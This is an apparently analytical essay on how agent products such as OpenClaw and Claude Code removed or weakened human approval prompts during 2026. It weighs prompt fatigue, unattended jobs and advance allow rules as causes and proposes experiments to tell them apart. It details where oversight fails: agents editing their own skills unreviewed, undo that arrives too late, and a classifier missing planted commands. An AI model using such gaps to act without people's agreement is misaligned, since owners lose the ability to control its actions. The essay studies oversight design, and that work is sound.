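In June 2026, an agent had to create a proposal to change a skill through OpenClaw's Skill Workshop. By default, OpenClaw asked the user for approval before the agent could apply, reject or quarantine the proposal. Autonomous learning, in which the agent creates proposals that nobody requested, was off by default.

OpenClaw removed these approval prompts by default in version 2026.8.1 and described them as redundant. By September, an owner who wanted the prompts back had to set the approval policy to `pending`, according to OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring*. If nobody answered a restored prompt before it expired, the proposal stayed as it was.

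Whether the prompt was redundant depends on who started the change. If a user had just typed "apply the morning-catchup proposal", asking again added little. If the agent decided on its own to apply the proposal, the prompt was the only point at which a person had to agree.

The October releases went further. According to an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, version 2026.10.4 by default let a background review edit the agent's own skills without making a proposal or saving the earlier version. A test version published on 15 October, 2026.10.10-beta.1, removed proposals altogether. All changes took effect immediately, but OpenClaw saved the previous version each time so that the owner could undo the change.

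That test version also affected owners who had chosen `propose` mode to review changes first. OpenClaw's repair command switched their setting to `off` and archived the waiting proposals without installing them. These owners did not get automatic changes, but their agents stopped learning in the background, according to the guide without notice.

By late November, OpenClaw again offered optional review before changes through a `propose` mode, which now used drafts instead of proposals. Changes still took effect immediately by default. Over about six months, the default had gone from asking before a change to offering an undo afterward.

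Undo is a weaker control because the owner has to notice the change. OpenClaw lists the change in its own interface but does not notify the owner in their chat channels by default. If a background review alters a skill on Monday afternoon and the owner undoes the change on Friday morning, a nightly job may have used the altered skill four times, and restoring the file does not recall any messages the job sent.

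OpenClaw's release notes do not give unattended running as the reason for any of this. The link is plausible because a background review starts after a stretch of conversation, when the owner may have left and a prompt could go unanswered. But that is an inference, and OpenClaw's word "redundant" fits irritation with repeated questions just as well.

### How many systems let users suppress approval

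Changes in defaults matter less if users were already switching approval prompts off. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 can ask for approval during a run. They don't say how many of the 15 also let users reduce or skip these prompts, but they name several, including Manus and Devin, which work in their own isolated environments.

| How users get fewer prompts | Systems named |
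|---|---|
| Always allow a particular action | Claude Code, Manus |
| Grant permissions for a whole session | Copilot CLI, Cursor |
| Skip all approvals | Copilot CLI, Cursor |
| Run steps automatically inside a sandbox | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot |
| Approve a plan instead of each step | Devin |

At least seven of the 15 therefore have some way to reduce prompts. In five of them (Claude Code, Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor and OpenClaw), users can suppress prompts directly. OpenClaw's owners, for example, can choose to always allow a command or to run without prompts. The true number is probably higher, because the survey only gives examples.

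Confirmation prompts can fall sharply even without a mode that skips all of them. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cuts prompts in Claude Code by 84%, for example from 50 to eight.

Users also rarely take permissions back. Wang and colleagues found that in most systems each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that nothing prompts the user to narrow it again. Confirmation can therefore decline even in attended sessions.

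The survey is weaker evidence of how people use these systems, because a product counts as having runtime approval even if most of its users have switched the prompts off. It also went out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues concluded that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and took this as a sign that companies had found human participation more reliable. Claude Code's auto mode was already in preview at the time, and five months later it was the general default for interactive sessions.

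### Where confirmation survives or returns

Contrary to what the argument predicts, some products ask for confirmation when a user is present and skip it when no one is. Glean's confirmation cards can stay on for users who are present while the same action runs on a timer without one. Anthropic says that the first time a Claude Code agent in auto mode uses its file tools to read something outside its working directories, an interactive session asks the user, while a `-p` run or background session reads the file without asking.

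Anthropic has also added confirmation prompts. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that Claude Code would ask before writing certain files that can run code, such as shell startup files, even in the mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically. Since 19 October, a mod can require a person's approval for a particular action, and Claude Code refuses the action if it cannot ask anyone.

Several unattended defaults have become stricter, including those for Hermes's scheduled jobs and Claude Code's non-interactive runs. In March, OpenClaw made installing a skill's dependencies through the Gateway fail by default if the scan finds critical problems or cannot finish, according to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1* (2026). An owner may have to override the result explicitly.

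Better ways to reach people may bring confirmation back. On 14 October, Anthropic added a private card to Claude in Slack with the choices "Allow once" and "Deny" for connector actions that need approval. Claude had previously refused those actions. OpenClaw can send approval requests to Slack, Telegram and iMessage. If the owner of a job can answer from a phone within a minute, a prompt no longer means losing the whole run, and the second step of the argument is much weaker. That step still holds at 02:00, when the owner is unlikely to answer.

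### Would prompt fatigue alone have had the same effect?

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for auto mode in March 2026 and reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. This fatigue affects people who are present, so it could explain the new defaults even if unattended jobs played no part.

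The 93% approval rate does not show how carefully people approve. If 70 of 1,000 prompts are for actions the user would not want, a careful user who refuses exactly those 70 has an approval rate of 93%. A user who refuses 70 prompts at random has the same rate but stops only about five of the unwanted actions.

The figure also doesn't measure whether the approvals were correct. If one prompt in 100 is for something harmful, a person who always clicks "yes" without reading is right 99% of the time. Some refusals are also unrelated to safety, because the user may just prefer a different command. Judging whether users were careful or correct requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

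In Anthropic's test with planted commands, auto mode blocked far more than the paid testers did. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so combining their blocks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had little at stake, but the result is still much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

Anthropic's data on settings points the same way. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters, such as Python, which permits nearly as much. If these two figures refer only to users with a rule, the two groups together still make up about 24% of all active users.

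A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. For developers who worked that way, moving to auto mode adds a check by a reviewing model where they had none before. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely.

Fatigue is therefore enough to explain much of the change in Claude Code's starting mode, and is probably the better explanation. It does not explain why Anthropic removed the prompt about deleting a home directory from the desktop app and VS Code. That prompt appears rarely, so few people can have grown tired of it, and Anthropic said it removed the prompt to meet the needs of unattended sessions.

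Tired users also do not have to lose their prompts. Wang and colleagues compare the problem with browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people used to ignore. Researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and more people then heeded them. Claude Code users already respond differently to less frequent, larger questions: they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. (Some of that difference may be a matter of taste, since a plan offers more to disagree with.)

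Better questions help only if someone is there to read them, and this may be where unattended running matters most. If a product is used only while someone is present, its developer can respond to fatigue with fewer and clearer prompts. A product that must also work overnight needs a method that works without an answer, and using that method everywhere is less work than maintaining two. This last point is an inference from how software teams generally work, and none of the companies has given it as a reason.

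### Is approval in advance simply better?

Another explanation is that teams are replacing confirmation with advance approval because it is better, since someone writing a rule considers it once and has more time to think than someone answering a prompt. On this view, unattended jobs merely gave teams an occasion to adopt a method they should have used all along.

Some organisations seem to have made such a decision. Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees as part of a standard way of developing software. When Anthropic first changed the default for smaller plans, it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review the change.

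The permissions that many users wrote are less encouraging. A rule that allows every Python command approves almost anything, and users consider it once, if at all. Users who save a rule by answering "don't ask again" give that answer no more thought than any other answer to a prompt. Advance approval of this kind comes from fatigue, and it extends one hurried decision to every later session.

The explanation also fits the new defaults poorly. A user who has never chosen a mode starts in auto mode and gets a notice the first time, without having weighed the risks in advance. Anthropic weighed them instead, and it knows how often its classifier errs on test sets but not which database in a particular company is irreplaceable.

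Advance approval is probably better when someone checks the skill first, as the team does when it reads `dependency-update` and records its hash. The available figures suggest that few individual users make such checks. The figures do not cover policies that organisations write and review, which may be considerably more careful.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations imply different patterns in which prompts disappear, and for whom. If fatigue is the main cause, developers would first remove frequent prompts that users nearly always approve. If unattended running is the cause, they would also remove rare prompts that block long jobs. The questions about ordinary file edits and shell commands fit fatigue, and the deletion prompt fits unattended running. A complete list of removed prompts, with how often each appeared and how often users refused it, would be much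 better evidence than these few cases.

A company with usage records could also check whether individual users write broad allow rules before or after they set up their first scheduled job, and whether rules written for a job later apply in the same person's daytime sessions. If people who never schedule anything suppress prompts at the same rate as everyone else, unattended running cannot be the main cause.

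Since 23 October 2026, Enterprise owners have been able to decide by role who may use Claude Code's cloud sessions, so researchers could also compare developers with and without access at the same company. Managers may give access to people who already want more automation, which would bias the comparison. Assigning access at random for a few weeks would remove that bias.

The rollout of auto mode could test whether the effect runs in the opposite direction. Some customers got the new default on 14 August and others only on 28 September, 45 days later. If developers in the first group began leaving their sessions alone for longer during those weeks and those in the second group did not, removing the prompts was leading to more unattended work.

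Testing the case for advance approval requires an experiment in which researchers plant the same harmful commands in two jobs. One group of developers could spend 20 minutes reading a skill and writing rules before its job starts, while another spends the same total time answering prompts as its job runs. The researchers would count how many harmful commands ran in each job and how much legitimate work each group blocked. They should repeat the job a month later with a changed skill and the original rules, because a policy that works well when it is written may do much worse once the files have changed.
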